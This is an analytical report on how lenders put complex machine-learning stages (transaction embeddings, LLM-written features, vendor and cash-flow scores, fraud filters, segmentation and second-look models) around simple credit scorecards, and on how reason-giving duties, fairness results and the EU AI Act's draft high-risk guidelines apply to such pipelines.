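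Nubank trained its network on 203 million records, each labelled by whether the customer was 65 days late six months later. The bank uses it to predict whether customers would default if it raised their credit limits. The network's embedding adds to the ordinary features but can't replace them. In a smaller test, the 291 features alone did 0.96 per cent worse than a joint model that combined them with the transformer, and the transformer alone did 2.83 per cent worse. However, Braithwaite and colleagues lost no accuracy when they dropped 90 per cent of the hand-built transaction features that the network had made redundant. A lender that did the same would have fewer readable features to cite when it refused someone credit.

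They also found an error that nobody could have spotted by inspecting the final model. When customers repaid "buy now, pay later" purchases early, the bank's systems changed the timestamps of the original transactions, which leaked information about the future into the training data. The team caught it by comparing current records with older snapshots.

Nubank's *Nu Holdings Ltd Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Financial Results* credits nuFormer with supporting the company's largest quarterly gain in credit card market share in ten quarters. Nubank plans to extend nuFormer to other loans in Brazil and to credit cards in Mexico. It has also claimed a 70 per cent reduction in risk for an equivalent population. A 1.25 per cent gain in AUC would not normally reduce risk by anywhere near that much, so the two figures probably rest on different comparisons.

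The card network Visa and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace have also trained models on sequences of consumer transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow for loan underwriting. Visa trained the model in *TREASURE* (2025) on about six billion transactions and can supply the model's embeddings to other applications. However, the test that *TREASURE* reports concerns abnormal card behaviour, so it is not evidence about lending.

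### Features that language models write

A language model can also produce features with plain definitions. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tested this at Amazon Web Services in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, to write ten yes-or-no questions about credit applicants and answer them for each applicant. A logistic regression then made a prediction from the answers. They showed the language model which applicants the regression had got wrong and which questions had helped, asked for better questions, and repeated this up to 15 times.

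They used 500 applicants from the FICO home-equity data, which Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues also used for their interpretable model. The final questions gave 69.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.3 per cent for the initial questions and 50.7 per cent when the language model judged applicants directly. Each test set had only 100 people, so rewriting the questions produced about four more correct predictions per set. The researchers chose logistic regression because its weights are transparent, and they cite American lenders' duty to give reasons. They have not shown that any lender uses the method.

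There is no good reason to use a language model to answer the questions for data like these. One question is whether the "net fraction of revolving burden" is above 40. The researchers turned a table of numbers into text and had the language model compare a number in that text with 40, which one line of ordinary code would do without mistakes. Butler and colleagues warn that errors in the model's answers can corrupt otherwise transparent logic. The method makes more sense for loan descriptions or annual reports, where the information is not already in a column.

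A plain-language definition can also be wrong. One of the ten questions is about the months since the applicant's last "illegal trade", which the language model described as "recent illegal-trade activity". In a credit file, a trade is an account, and the phrase is probably a garbled label for a missed payment. An applicant who received this description as a reason code might think the lender was accusing them of a crime.

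There is plenty of other research of this kind. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models and credit risk published since 2020. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT inferred borrowers' personality traits from their loan descriptions, and a separate model then used those traits along with ordinary data. An applicant would find "conscientiousness" a far more familiar term than $z_{412}$, but could not check the lender's figure for either, and would probably object more to being scored on conscientiousness.

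### Accuracy or compliance

Nubank's reasons are commercial. Braithwaite and colleagues wanted better predictions and less manual work on features. Nubank (2026) says the system lets it lend safely to people whom less detailed models would exclude. In Bloomberg Government's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients’ Credit-Card Limits* (2025), Nubank's chief financial officer described better underwriting as a way to grow. The bank's previous model was already a set of boosted trees, so adding embeddings did not keep the model looking simple. When the bank found that a neural network used the embeddings better than trees did, it switched to one, which made the final model more complex.

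Two of the systems in the table end in a linear model, but not to satisfy a regulator. Revolut's researchers used logistic regression because they could fit it in a couple of minutes, whereas boosted trees took longer and needed separate tuning for each task. They treated it mainly as a quick check before fine-tuning. Babaev and colleagues chose a linear last layer because it predicted best among the several designs they tried. They acknowledge that some countries consider black boxes a "no-go" for credit scoring, but they hoped that explanation tools would improve and did not put a scorecard at the end.

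These results show why a lender barred from using a neural network as its final model could be tempted to use one to produce features instead, since it would lose only a modest amount of accuracy. Nubank's embeddings gave boosted trees 0.97 of the 1.25 per cent gain, more than three quarters, even though the final model was separate from the transformer. Revolut's logistic regression kept about 86 per cent of the gain in AUC. It lost more on a measure that focuses on finding the few defaulters, and fine-tuning improved that measure by a further 10.3 per cent. The duty to give reasons would still be an obstacle to using a network this way.

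The clearest example of a final model kept linear for compliance is older and much smaller. In *A two-stage hybrid model by using artificial neural networks as feature construction algorithms*, Wang, Ni and Stone (2018) used data from Atlanticus, an American credit card company where one of them worked. They write that regulation makes logistic regression the only acceptable tool at many financial institutions, so they built features with neural networks and kept logistic regression as the final model.

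From 178 credit variables, they picked the 50 pairs that seemed to interact most and trained a tiny network on each pair. One pair was the number of recently updated open card accounts, $a$, and the total balance on them, $c$, both converted to weights of evidence. Its network fits on one line:

$$\hat y = \sigma\big(-2.805 - 3.168\,\sigma(-0.745 + 1.630\,a - 2.255\,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

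As printed, this can never exceed 5.7 per cent, but the paper reports that 80 per cent of customers responded, so there is probably a misprint. The feature is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of two variables. It would make an awkward reason code, but a person could calculate it by hand, unlike a transformer's embedding.

Three of the six inputs in their illustrative final model were features of this kind. The model's AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.756 for an ordinary regression with six inputs. That comparison overstates the networks' advantage, because the three constructed features draw on six variables, so the model uses nine variables in total. Ordinary regressions with eight and ten inputs reached 0.768 and 0.775, which roughly halves the advantage. Wang and colleagues note that institutions prefer final models with about ten features, which makes combined features attractive.

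The paper shows that people working with a lender considered this design because of regulation. But it proposes a system rather than describing one in use, and its main model predicted who would respond to a card offer, not who would default. A smaller test on public home-equity data did concern default. None of the deployed or field-tested systems above used a linear final model to satisfy a rule.

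Old computer systems, as well as regulation, keep final models simple. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) attributes retail banks' preference for logistic regression and shallow trees both to supervisors' demands and to old systems that can run only simple calculations. AFME also mentions old systems as an obstacle.

Nubank may soon provide a better test. In January 2026 the OCC conditionally approved its application for an American bank charter. If Nubank uses nuFormer in the United States, Regulation B will require it to give refused applicants specific reasons. If it then puts a scorecard after the transformer there but keeps the joint network in Brazil, regulation would be the most likely explanation for the difference, since the lender would be the same.

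## Bureau scores and vendor scores as single inputs

A score bought from a credit bureau can take up one line of a scorecard but contain more calculation than all the other lines, and its formula belongs to another firm. It still looks much easier to understand than one entry of an embedding, because most people know roughly what a credit score is. Two of the readable models described earlier had a line like this. A FICO score was the top-ranked feature in Schwartz and colleagues' data, and Chen and colleagues' model included the External Risk Estimate.

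### What a lender can buy

Bureaus sell their data at different stages of processing. A raw record might show that a card has a limit of $6,000, a balance of $3,000 and no missed payments. The bureau uses many such records to compute attributes, such as the number of accounts that have ever been 60 days late. A finished score combines many attributes into one number.

Attributes can already involve a good deal of calculation. Suppose two applicants each owe $3,000 on a card with a $6,000 limit, so both use 50 per cent of their limit. Twenty-four months ago the first owed $5,400 and the second owed $600, and both balances have moved steadily since. A trend attribute could measure the average monthly change in the balance, which is −$100 for the first applicant and +$100 for the second. This distinguishes the applicant who is paying off debt from the one who is adding to it, and a lender could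 still explain it to either of them.

That is much harder with a finished score. Write $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for the bureau's attributes and $S$ for the function that turns them into a score. If the lender adds the score to its own features, its final model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + w_S\,S(a_1,\dots,a_m).$$

The lender chooses $w_S$. It sees every applicant's score, usually with a few short reasons for a low one, and it can check how many of its own past borrowers defaulted at each score. If it pays for the attributes, it can see those too, but it normally can't see $S$ itself. It could train a model to imitate $S$, as Unceta and colleagues did with BBVA's pipeline, but their copies were less accurate than the originals.

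A bought score can also make the other lines of a lender's scorecard misleading. Suppose an applicant's card use rises from 30 to 70 per cent of their limits. In an invented scorecard, they lose 10 points on the card-use line. The rise also lowers their bureau score from 700 to 660, which takes off another 15 points on the bureau-score line. The full penalty is 25 points, but anyone reading the card-use line would think it was 10. The lender can't work out the other 15 from its own points table without knowing how the bureau's formula treats card use.

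Sometimes a lender uses a bought score to decide applications directly, rather than as an input to another model. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), drafted with a working group of large American banks, gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants with a score of 700 or more and rejects those below 600. The vendor's model is the final model for both groups, and the lender's own analysis matters only for applicants in between.

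### How the makers build their scores

Two of the most widely used general scores in the United States, FICO and VantageScore, both run from 300 to 850. FinRegLab lists five kinds of bureau data that scoring models usually use: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts, and recent applications and new accounts. This list is not enough to calculate a score, because it does not show how much a particular late payment lowers the score or how the model combines the five kinds of data.

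Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States, has used a neural network as the scoring model itself, a technology it calls NeuroDecision. In *Q&A*, an interview by Conlan (2020), Chris Yasko of Equifax's data science lab describes a neural network as a "scorecard of scorecards", which is a fair description of a small one. Each unit in the middle layer adds up weighted attributes and passes the total through a curve, much as a logistic regression does, and the last layer adds up the results.

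Equifax wanted to keep flexible models from fitting noise. Yasko's example is the total balance on a person's cards. Default rates generally rise with the balance, but with small dips along the way. A network that learned those dips might lower the score of somebody who had just paid off part of their debt. If the lender had told that person to reduce their balances, the advice would have hurt them.

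Equifax therefore constrains the network so that each attribute can push the score only in the expected direction. One simple way to do this starts from the formula for a network with one middle layer:

$$S = v_0 + \sum_k v_k\,\sigma\Big(u_{k0} + \sum_j u_{kj}a_j\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a curve that always rises, such as the one in logistic regression. A small increase in attribute $a_j$ changes the score at the rate

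$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k v_k\,u_{kj}\,\sigma'(\cdot),$$

and $\sigma'$ is always positive. If higher values of $a_j$ are supposed to be good, the developer can require every product $v_ku_{kj}$ to be zero or more, and the score can then never fall as $a_j$ rises. For an attribute that is supposed to be bad, every product must be zero or less.

The reasons come from the same network. For each attribute, the software calculates how much the score would rise if that attribute had its best value and the others stayed the same, then ranks the attributes by that gain. Suppose an applicant scores 640. The best value for card use would raise the score to 675, and having no late payments would raise it to 665, so card use ranks first. In a scorecard, fixing both would raise the score to 700. In a network it might reach 715, because the gain from fixing one problem can depend on whether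 the other is fixed. NeuroDecision returns a three-digit score and four reasons, plus a fifth for credit inquiries.

Yasko calls the result "fully explainable". The constraint usefully guarantees the direction of each effect but not its size, and nobody could work through a large network of this kind by hand. The promise that sensible action always raises the score holds only if nothing else in the file changes. For example, an applicant who takes out a new loan to pay off their cards improves one attribute but may worsen two others. Yasko told Conlan that a properly tuned network always performs at least as well as logistic regression, with a gain of "greater than or equal to zero-percent".

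American lenders' duty to give reasons clearly shaped this design. Yasko repeatedly cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act and Regulation B, and argues that explanations from a separate, simpler model do not satisfy them. This is Equifax's reading of the law, and it counts against rival methods. But Equifax responded to the duty by constraining a complicated model rather than hiding one behind a simple model. A lender can use NeuroDecision openly as its final model or put its score into a scorecard, and the technology is no better suited to the second use than to the first.

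### Scores built on bank accounts

All these scores depend on a record of borrowing. FinRegLab reports that about a quarter of American adults have little or no traditional credit history, and that in 2020 about 12.5 per cent lacked enough data for the most common scores. Many of them have bank accounts, so vendors have started to sell scores based on bank account data instead.

To produce a cash-flow score, a vendor needs the applicant's permission to read their account. Software sorts the transactions into types, such as wages, rent and transfers between the person's own accounts. It then computes attributes such as the average balance over 90 days, the number of overdrafts and how much income varies from month to month. A model fitted to past loans turns these attributes into a score. An error in sorting can affect the score. If the software mistakes a loan from a relative for wages, it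 will overstate the applicant's income, and the lender will see a slightly better score but not the error behind it.

FF News' *Experian Launches Cashflow Score to Signal New Era of Open Banking-Powered Lending* reports a claim by Experian, another of the three bureaus, that its cashflow score improves predictive performance by up to 25 per cent over conventional credit scores. That can't be a gain in AUC over a good score, since a 25 per cent gain on an AUC of 0.80 would give 1.0, a perfect ranking. It may refer to another measure or to a group that conventional scores handle badly. Yasko advised lenders to be sceptical of a promised 20 per cent lift, but that advice concerned models built on ordinary credit files, where there is less left to discover.

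FICO has worked with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, on a version of its UltraFICO score that maps cash-flow information onto the ordinary FICO scale. A lender can then keep its existing cutoffs. Sinay and colleagues rescaled their boosted trees for the same reason. But two people's scores of 680 may then be based on quite different kinds of data.

FinRegLab makes a more cautious case for such data. Traditional scores contain little information about how people manage their money outside credit, so some lenders want to add account data, particularly for applicants who are hard to assess on credit history alone. The framework suggests that wider access to accounts could lead to more predictive models that combine both kinds of data. A lender that hopes for the extra accuracy therefore has a reason to use both, even without a rule about final models. But this potential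 gain is unmeasured, and the banks that helped draft the framework have an interest in these models.

The framework also distinguishes new data from new methods. Some lenders may start by using non-traditional data in traditional regressions, while others may adopt machine learning but use only bureau data.

New data can also bring in information that a lender is not supposed to use. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that lenders who rely on rental and job histories may lend unfairly by proxy. A proxy is a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one. For instance, long gaps in employment might partly identify women who have had children. A scorecard could have this problem even if every line were readable, and the problem is harder to spot when a vendor has combined the records into a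 score.

PYMNTS adds that a lender refusing a borrower must name the supplier of a rental history when the history came in a consumer report, so the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained it. The source of a feature can therefore matter to the applicant as much as how it is calculated.

A lender can use new data without hiding a complex model behind a simple one. FinRegLab reports that some American banks have begun adjusting their modelling and compliance practices to use machine learning in underwriting, with or without new data sources. It also reports that regulatory and technical considerations have slowed banks down, so the rules may discourage complex final models without prohibiting them.

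### SCHUFA's simple score and the products beside it

The German credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, is an unusual test case because it simplified its own score. On 17 March 2026 it launched a new consumer score with twelve criteria. Each criterion earns points, and SCHUFA says people can add them up to get a total between 100 and 999. Sources disagree on how many criteria the old system used. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the number at around 100, while IamExpat's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* gives 250.

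Under the old arrangement, SCHUFA gave consumers who asked for their score a "base score", which it calculated from its separate scores for different industries. People tried to improve this base score for nearly twenty years, but SCHUFA now says that it never passed the score to companies, so the score never played a role in any decision.

Companies see the same SCHUFA score as consumers only if they have switched to the new score, though SCHUFA advertises that both groups now see the same one. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25 per cent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Bank regulation is slowing the move to this simpler score. The transition runs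 until the end of 2028 because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before changing.

Germans also learned in September that lenders can buy more than the new score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), citing research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that banks can already get a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, and that SCHUFA plans more special models. Business customers can also buy aggregated information from a pool of up to 40 attributes, such as how many loans a person has or how much they owe on loans and leases. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) called the extra scores invisible, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that SCHUFA rejected the criticism.

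SCHUFA offered specialised and possibly complex products before it launched the simple score, which makes it less likely that they are a case of displacement. In a privacy notice of December 2023, more than two years before the launch, SCHUFA (2023) said that it offered sector-specific and even customer-specific models, because the chance that someone repays a mortgage may differ from the chance that they pay a mail-order bill. It also said that it could use complex non-linear methods as well as logistic regression. These products would count as displacement only if SCHUFA had moved something into them that the new score could no longer do, for example if banks had asked for the mortgage score because twelve criteria predicted too poorly. The reporting does not establish that this happened.

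IT Finanzmagazin harshly criticises SCHUFA's conduct but accepts that banks need such products, since a lender should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan. It objects to a breach of trust, because SCHUFA promised full transparency and then sold products that the promise did not cover. That complaint seems fair, because people who read the advertising would reasonably have assumed that there was nothing beyond the score they saw.

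It is also unclear how far the law prompted the new score. SCHUFA says it introduced the score because its previous ones dated from 2016, and because people now take out more small loans, use comparison sites and want control over their data. Blasek (2025) reports that SCHUFA dates its transparency drive to 2022, before the EU court's ruling of December 2023. But SCHUFA has an interest in appearing to have acted voluntarily, and legal pressure was building. SCHUFA (2026) blamed a fall in its underlying profit for 2025 partly on the cost of defending data protection lawsuits.

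A month after the launch, the German parliament passed a new scoring law. Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) explains that the law regulates which categories of data a score may use and what bureaus must disclose. It took effect in November, and the consumer federation vzbv has asked whether it will reliably cover every external score. The courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that in October the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's disclosures back to Dresden for a new hearing.

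Even the simple score has confused some people. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints from advice centres between March and May. One man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts could not understand his score of 695. Time at an address also affects the score, and another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. The complaints were selected because they stood out, so they can't show how common such confusion is, but they do show that people can be able to add up the score's twelve numbers without understanding why those twelve things count.

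### Why lenders buy scores

A lender knows how its own customers have repaid, and it can buy data from a bureau to learn what a new applicant owes elsewhere. This explains why lenders buy records and attributes, but not why they buy finished scores, since a lender with the attributes could build its own model.

A stronger reason to use a bureau score is the amount of data behind it. A lender that makes 2,000 loans a year, of which 3 per cent default, sees 60 defaults a year, far too few to fit a model with many features. A bureau can learn from millions of files. A widely known score also lets a lender compare this year's applicants with last year's, or describe a portfolio to an investor who has never seen the lender's own scorecard. These reasons would apply even if no regulator had asked for a simple model.

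Regulation could encourage lenders to use vendor scores, because a vendor supplies reasons with its score and spreads the cost of developing them over many customers. But a bank stays responsible for a model it buys, and FinRegLab notes that guidance emphasises checks before the purchase and monitoring afterwards. A bank that wanted to avoid scrutiny might find an outside model more troublesome than its own, because it has to answer for a formula it can't inspect. Tracing one decision through models owned by different firms is a separate technical problem.

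SCHUFA says that more and more companies now run their own scoring systems, which can combine its information with other data. For lenders that do this, the bureau is becoming a supplier of inputs, and its pool of 40 attributes suits that purpose better than a finished score would. An attribute such as the number of existing loans is also easier to explain than a score, so this trend may make some pipelines easier to understand.

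In Germany, the clearest regulatory push towards extra inputs comes from rules about data rather than models. A trade article in Kreditwesen (2026) argues that the EU's revised consumer credit rules will require lenders to consider current income, spending and commitments, which a traditional score often can't supply. It presents AI-based analysis of bank accounts as the complement to that score. A lender could instead ask for payslips and compute a few ratios, but if it buys the account analysis, the requirement to consider more information about applicants will have made its pipeline more complicated.

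## Filters, segments and second models around the score

Engineered features, embeddings and vendor scores change what goes into the final model. A lender can also leave that model alone and change which applicants reach it, or which version scores them.

### Who gets an offer

In the United States, some of this selection happens before anyone applies. A card issuer can give a credit bureau a list of criteria, such as a score above 680 and no recent bankruptcy, and buy the names of people who meet them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act permits this practice, called prescreening, only if the issuer makes those people a firm offer of credit. The issuer must honour the offer to anyone who still meets the criteria when they reply, though it can also check conditions it set in advance, such as a minimum income. To avoid wasting postage, issuers also use models that predict who will respond, like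 the one Wang, Ni and Stone built with neural-network features.

Suppose 50,000 people meet the credit criteria, a response model selects 10,000 of them, and 500 of those apply. An audit of the scorecard covers only the 500. The 40,000 left out by the response model get no reasons, because they never applied for credit. Being left out is milder than a refusal, since they can still apply on their own, but they may never hear about the card.

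Selection at this stage can also affect the terms people see. Ru and Schoar (2016), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, found that American card issuers offered less-educated people lower introductory rates but higher late and over-limit fees than they offered better-educated people. The study covered pricing and marketing, so it does not show whether rules on credit models influenced these choices.

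### A fraud filter in front of a scorecard

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender online. A machine-learning filter checks whether each applicant's name, address and phone number belong together, whether the same device has sent other applications, and whether any documents look altered. It removes 200 applications as possible fraud. The lender scores the remaining 800 with a ten-line scorecard and refuses 160 of them.

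In an invented example, a filter removes 200 of 1,000 applicants and the scorecard refuses 160 of the remaining 800. An auditor who examines the scorecard will find a refusal rate of 20 per cent and a readable reason for every refusal. But the lender has turned away 360 people, and 56 per cent of them never reached the scorecard. A filter this strict is probably unusual. If it removed only 50 people and the scorecard still refused 20 per cent of the rest, the filter would account for about a fifth of the exclusions.

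The lender may not know how many of the 200 were honest. If 30 of the 1,000 applicants were fraudsters and the filter caught 27 of them, it also removed 173 honest people. None of them will have a repayment record with this lender, so the mistake won't show up in its default figures. Scorecard rejections have the same problem, but fraud flags are easier to check because the lender can do it without lending money. It could verify a random 50 of the 200 by hand. If 43 were genuine, roughly 172 of the 200 probably were.

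Some of these people may not count as refused. A lender might respond to a fraud flag by asking for more documents and, if the applicant gives up, record the application as incomplete or withdrawn.

There seem to be no published data on how many loan applicants these filters remove, how many of those applicants are honest, or whether lenders made the filters more complicated after regulators put pressure on final models. American mortgage lenders have to report why they refuse people, but the standard reasons include "unverifiable information" rather than a fraud flag, so even this unusually detailed dataset can't distinguish refusals by a fraud filter from refusals by other checks. Lenders have a decent reason to keep their filters secret, since a published filter is easier to evade. Lenders have also long used machine learning to detect card fraud, and they can't have adopted it there to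 get round rules on scorecards, which counts against the idea that such rules pushed complexity into the filters.

Fixed refusal rules are easier to inspect because somebody wrote them down, but they can still mislead applicants even when the reasons given are true. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy in the last two years, then anyone whose debt payments exceed 45 per cent of income, then anyone with less than six months in their job. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, a person who fails all three is told only about the bankruptcy. They wait two years, apply again, and only then learn that their debt payments are also too high.

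### Many simple scorecards

When a lender keeps separate scorecards, write $k(x)$ for the segment, or group, to which it assigns an applicant with features $x$. The system computes

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{k(x)} + w_{k(x)}\cdot x,$$

so both the constant and the weights depend on the segment.

Using separate scorecards for different segments is another way to represent an interaction. In the earlier example with four groups of borrowers, where only high card use on a young account was risky, the lender could split applicants by account age and use two scorecards instead of a flag. Everyone with an old account gets log-odds of −3.89. People with young accounts get −3.89, plus 2.51 if their card use is high. Neither scorecard contains an interaction, but together they reproduce all four default rates exactly.

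A system with two segments is easy to understand. A segmentation tree ten levels deep could create 1,024 segments. If each had its own scorecard with a constant and ten weights, the lender would have to maintain 11,264 numbers, in addition to up to 1,023 splits. An applicant could still calculate their own score by hand, using ten yes-or-no questions and one short scorecard. But nobody could say how the lender treats late payments in general, because each of the 1,024 scorecards could treat them differently. If the lender removed all the weights and kept only the constants, each scorecard would be as simple as possible, but the whole system would be a decision tree with 1,024 leaves.

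The borders between segments also cause problems. Suppose the lender uses its thin-file scorecard for people whose oldest account is less than three years old. A late payment costs 40 points on that scorecard and 15 on the standard one, and the two are otherwise identical. An applicant whose oldest account is 35 months old scores 585 and misses a cutoff of 600. A month later, with nothing else changed, they would score 610. "Late payment" is an accurate reason for the refusal, but it omits that the age of the account determined how much the late payment mattered.

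Lenders usually segment applicants for ordinary reasons. People with thin files have fewer records to score, and those with past defaults differ from each other in ways that a general scorecard misses. A few segments that an analyst chose for such reasons don't threaten transparency much. But if an algorithm grouped applicants by embeddings of their bank transactions, the lender couldn't explain why someone was in segment 7 rather than segment 12, even though the embeddings wouldn't appear in any scorecard.

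### Second looks

Lenders can also use a second-look model to reconsider applicants whom the main model turned down, often with extra data such as bank transactions. In the example, suppose the lender runs boosted trees on the 160 applicants who failed the scorecard and approves 40 of them. An applicant now gets credit if they pass the filter and then pass either the scorecard or the second look.

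This arrangement helps those 40 people, and the lender learns from their repayments about a group it would otherwise never have observed. The boosted trees also make the final decision on every scored applicant who is refused. An American lender that took its reasons for refusal only from the scorecard would therefore probably give an incomplete explanation.

A lender could use boosted trees for nearly everyone by raising the scorecard's cutoff. If only 100 of the 800 passed, the other 700 would go to the trees. The lender could still describe the scorecard as its main model and the trees as a backup. There is no sign that lenders have done this on purpose, but a rule that covered only the main model would not stop them.

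### When fair stages make an unfair system

*Fairness Under Composition* (2018), by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, shows that algorithms that are fair on their own may not be fair when combined. The paper mainly uses a standard called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of a good outcome.

Take two applicants who are so alike that their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. At the fraud filter, one is certain to pass and the other has a 90 per cent chance. The scorecard stage treats them the same way, independently of the filter. Each stage is within the limit, but one applicant is certain to get the loan and the other has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The difference is now 19 points. (Individual fairness suits lending imperfectly, since any fixed cutoff separates people who score 599 from near-identical people who score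 601.)

Dwork and Ilvento also consider tasks that compete for the same person's attention, which is closer to marketing. A lender might bid the same amount to show its advertisement to everyone with the same credit prospects. If retailers pay a lot to reach new parents, new parents will see fewer of the lender's advertisements than others with the same credit prospects, even though the lender bid the same amount for both.

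Comparisons between groups can go wrong as well. Split the 1,000 applicants, before any second look, into two groups of 500:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Removed by the fraud filter | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Refused on the scorecard | 88 | 72 | 160 |
| Approved | 352 | 288 | 640 |

The lender refuses 20 per cent of the people it scores in each group, so the scorecard looks even-handed. But across the pipeline, it turns away about 30 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B. This gap might reflect a real difference in fraud. It could also arise because the filter checks details against existing records, and members of group B, perhaps recent immigrants, have fewer records to match. The second look can't close the gap, because the people the filter removed never reach it. Even if all 40 of its approvals went to group B, that group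 would have 328 approvals against 352 for group A.

An auditor also has to follow the same applicants through all the stages, because checking each stage separately can miss a difference in how many people the lender rejects from each group. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and its fraud filter and scorecard would each reject 20 per cent of both groups if tested on everyone. If the same 100 members of group A fail both tests, but different members of group B fail each one, the lender rejects 100 people from group A and 200 from group B. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that naive auditing can miss systematic unfairness, and that a pipeline with only two stages can be arbitrarily unfair.

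These are mathematical results, and measured evidence from lending is scarce. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, is one of the few studies to separate an automated system's recommendation from the lender's eventual decision. It uses data on American mortgage applications that include both. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favourable recommendation. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of that remainder. The findings are reassuring about what lenders do after the algorithm, but the study covers only people who had already applied, so it can't show who saw an offer in the first place.

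### Which stages the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act's heavy duties apply to uses it classifies as high-risk, such as credit scoring, so a lender needs to know whether that classification also covers the stages around its scoring model. The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission released the draft on 19 May after missing a February deadline (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

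The Commission had apparently not published its final guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by early December. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised the final text by the end of the year. Lenders have until 2 December 2027, when the duties for credit scoring begin to apply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Like the earlier guidelines on the definition of AI, the final text will not be binding.

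Where several AI systems jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft provides that "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The Commission says this is to prevent companies from avoiding the rules through system design, and adds that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". This principle covers credit scoring because paragraph 69 applies that part of the draft to every high-risk use on the Act's list. A tree that sends applicants to 1,024 scorecards would therefore count as one system with its scorecards.

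However, paragraph 75 begins with "several AI systems". If a stand-alone logistic regression is not AI, as banks argue, then a machine-learning filter followed by a scorecard contains only one AI system, and a lender could claim there is nothing to combine. The whole pipeline is probably better seen as an AI system with a regression inside it, but the draft does not rule out the lender's argument.

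The Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The two most relevant of its four exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks and tasks that prepare for an assessment. Software that sorts documents into folders or spots duplicates can qualify. The European Commission wants authorities to read the exemptions narrowly, and says the procedural exemption does not cover software that scores or ranks data. A preparatory task must have very little effect on the assessment that follows, and a specific evaluation of someone's case does not count as preparatory.

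It is unclear how much this leaves for an automated lender. Under paragraph 76, a preparatory function must not produce outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A program that reads an applicant's income from a scanned payslip produces such an output if the income goes straight into the scorecard, even though the program makes no judgement about the applicant. In one of its examples, the Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information. The difference seems to be that an automated pipeline has no such official.

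A system loses its exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. An algorithm that assigns applicants to segments according to their finances almost certainly does this. The rule only removes an exemption from systems that already serve one of the listed uses, so the shorthand people often use, "profiling is always high-risk", is misleading. A model that picks customers for a marketing campaign also profiles them, but the European Commission places it outside the credit category as long as its classification plays no part in assessing creditworthiness.

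Prescreened offers are harder to classify because the lender picks people partly by their credit risk. A model that predicts default to decide who gets a pre-approved loan would most likely be high-risk, whichever department runs it. But in its examples of customer segmentation and pricing simulations, the Commission says that both still belong to an earlier step, even though their outputs may be used "further downstream". A lender could quote this to defend almost any early stage, and it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 75.

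A second-look model is much more clearly high-risk, since its only job is to reassess whether someone should get credit. The exemption for improving the result of a completed human activity would not apply, because it does not cover improvements that change a person's legal or economic position, as turning a refusal into a loan does. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either.

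### Fraud filters and capital models

The Act excludes AI for detecting financial fraud from the credit category, and the European Commission's draft interprets this exception broadly. Under paragraph 308, a system intended to detect fraud stays outside the category "even if its output may be used for the creditworthiness assessment". That is hard to reconcile with assessing split systems as a whole. The draft is stricter about checks for money laundering, which can become high-risk if they are functionally linked to a credit assessment. It also classifies as high-risk a system that flags applications for public benefits, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal, although a fraud flag can have the same effect on a loan application.

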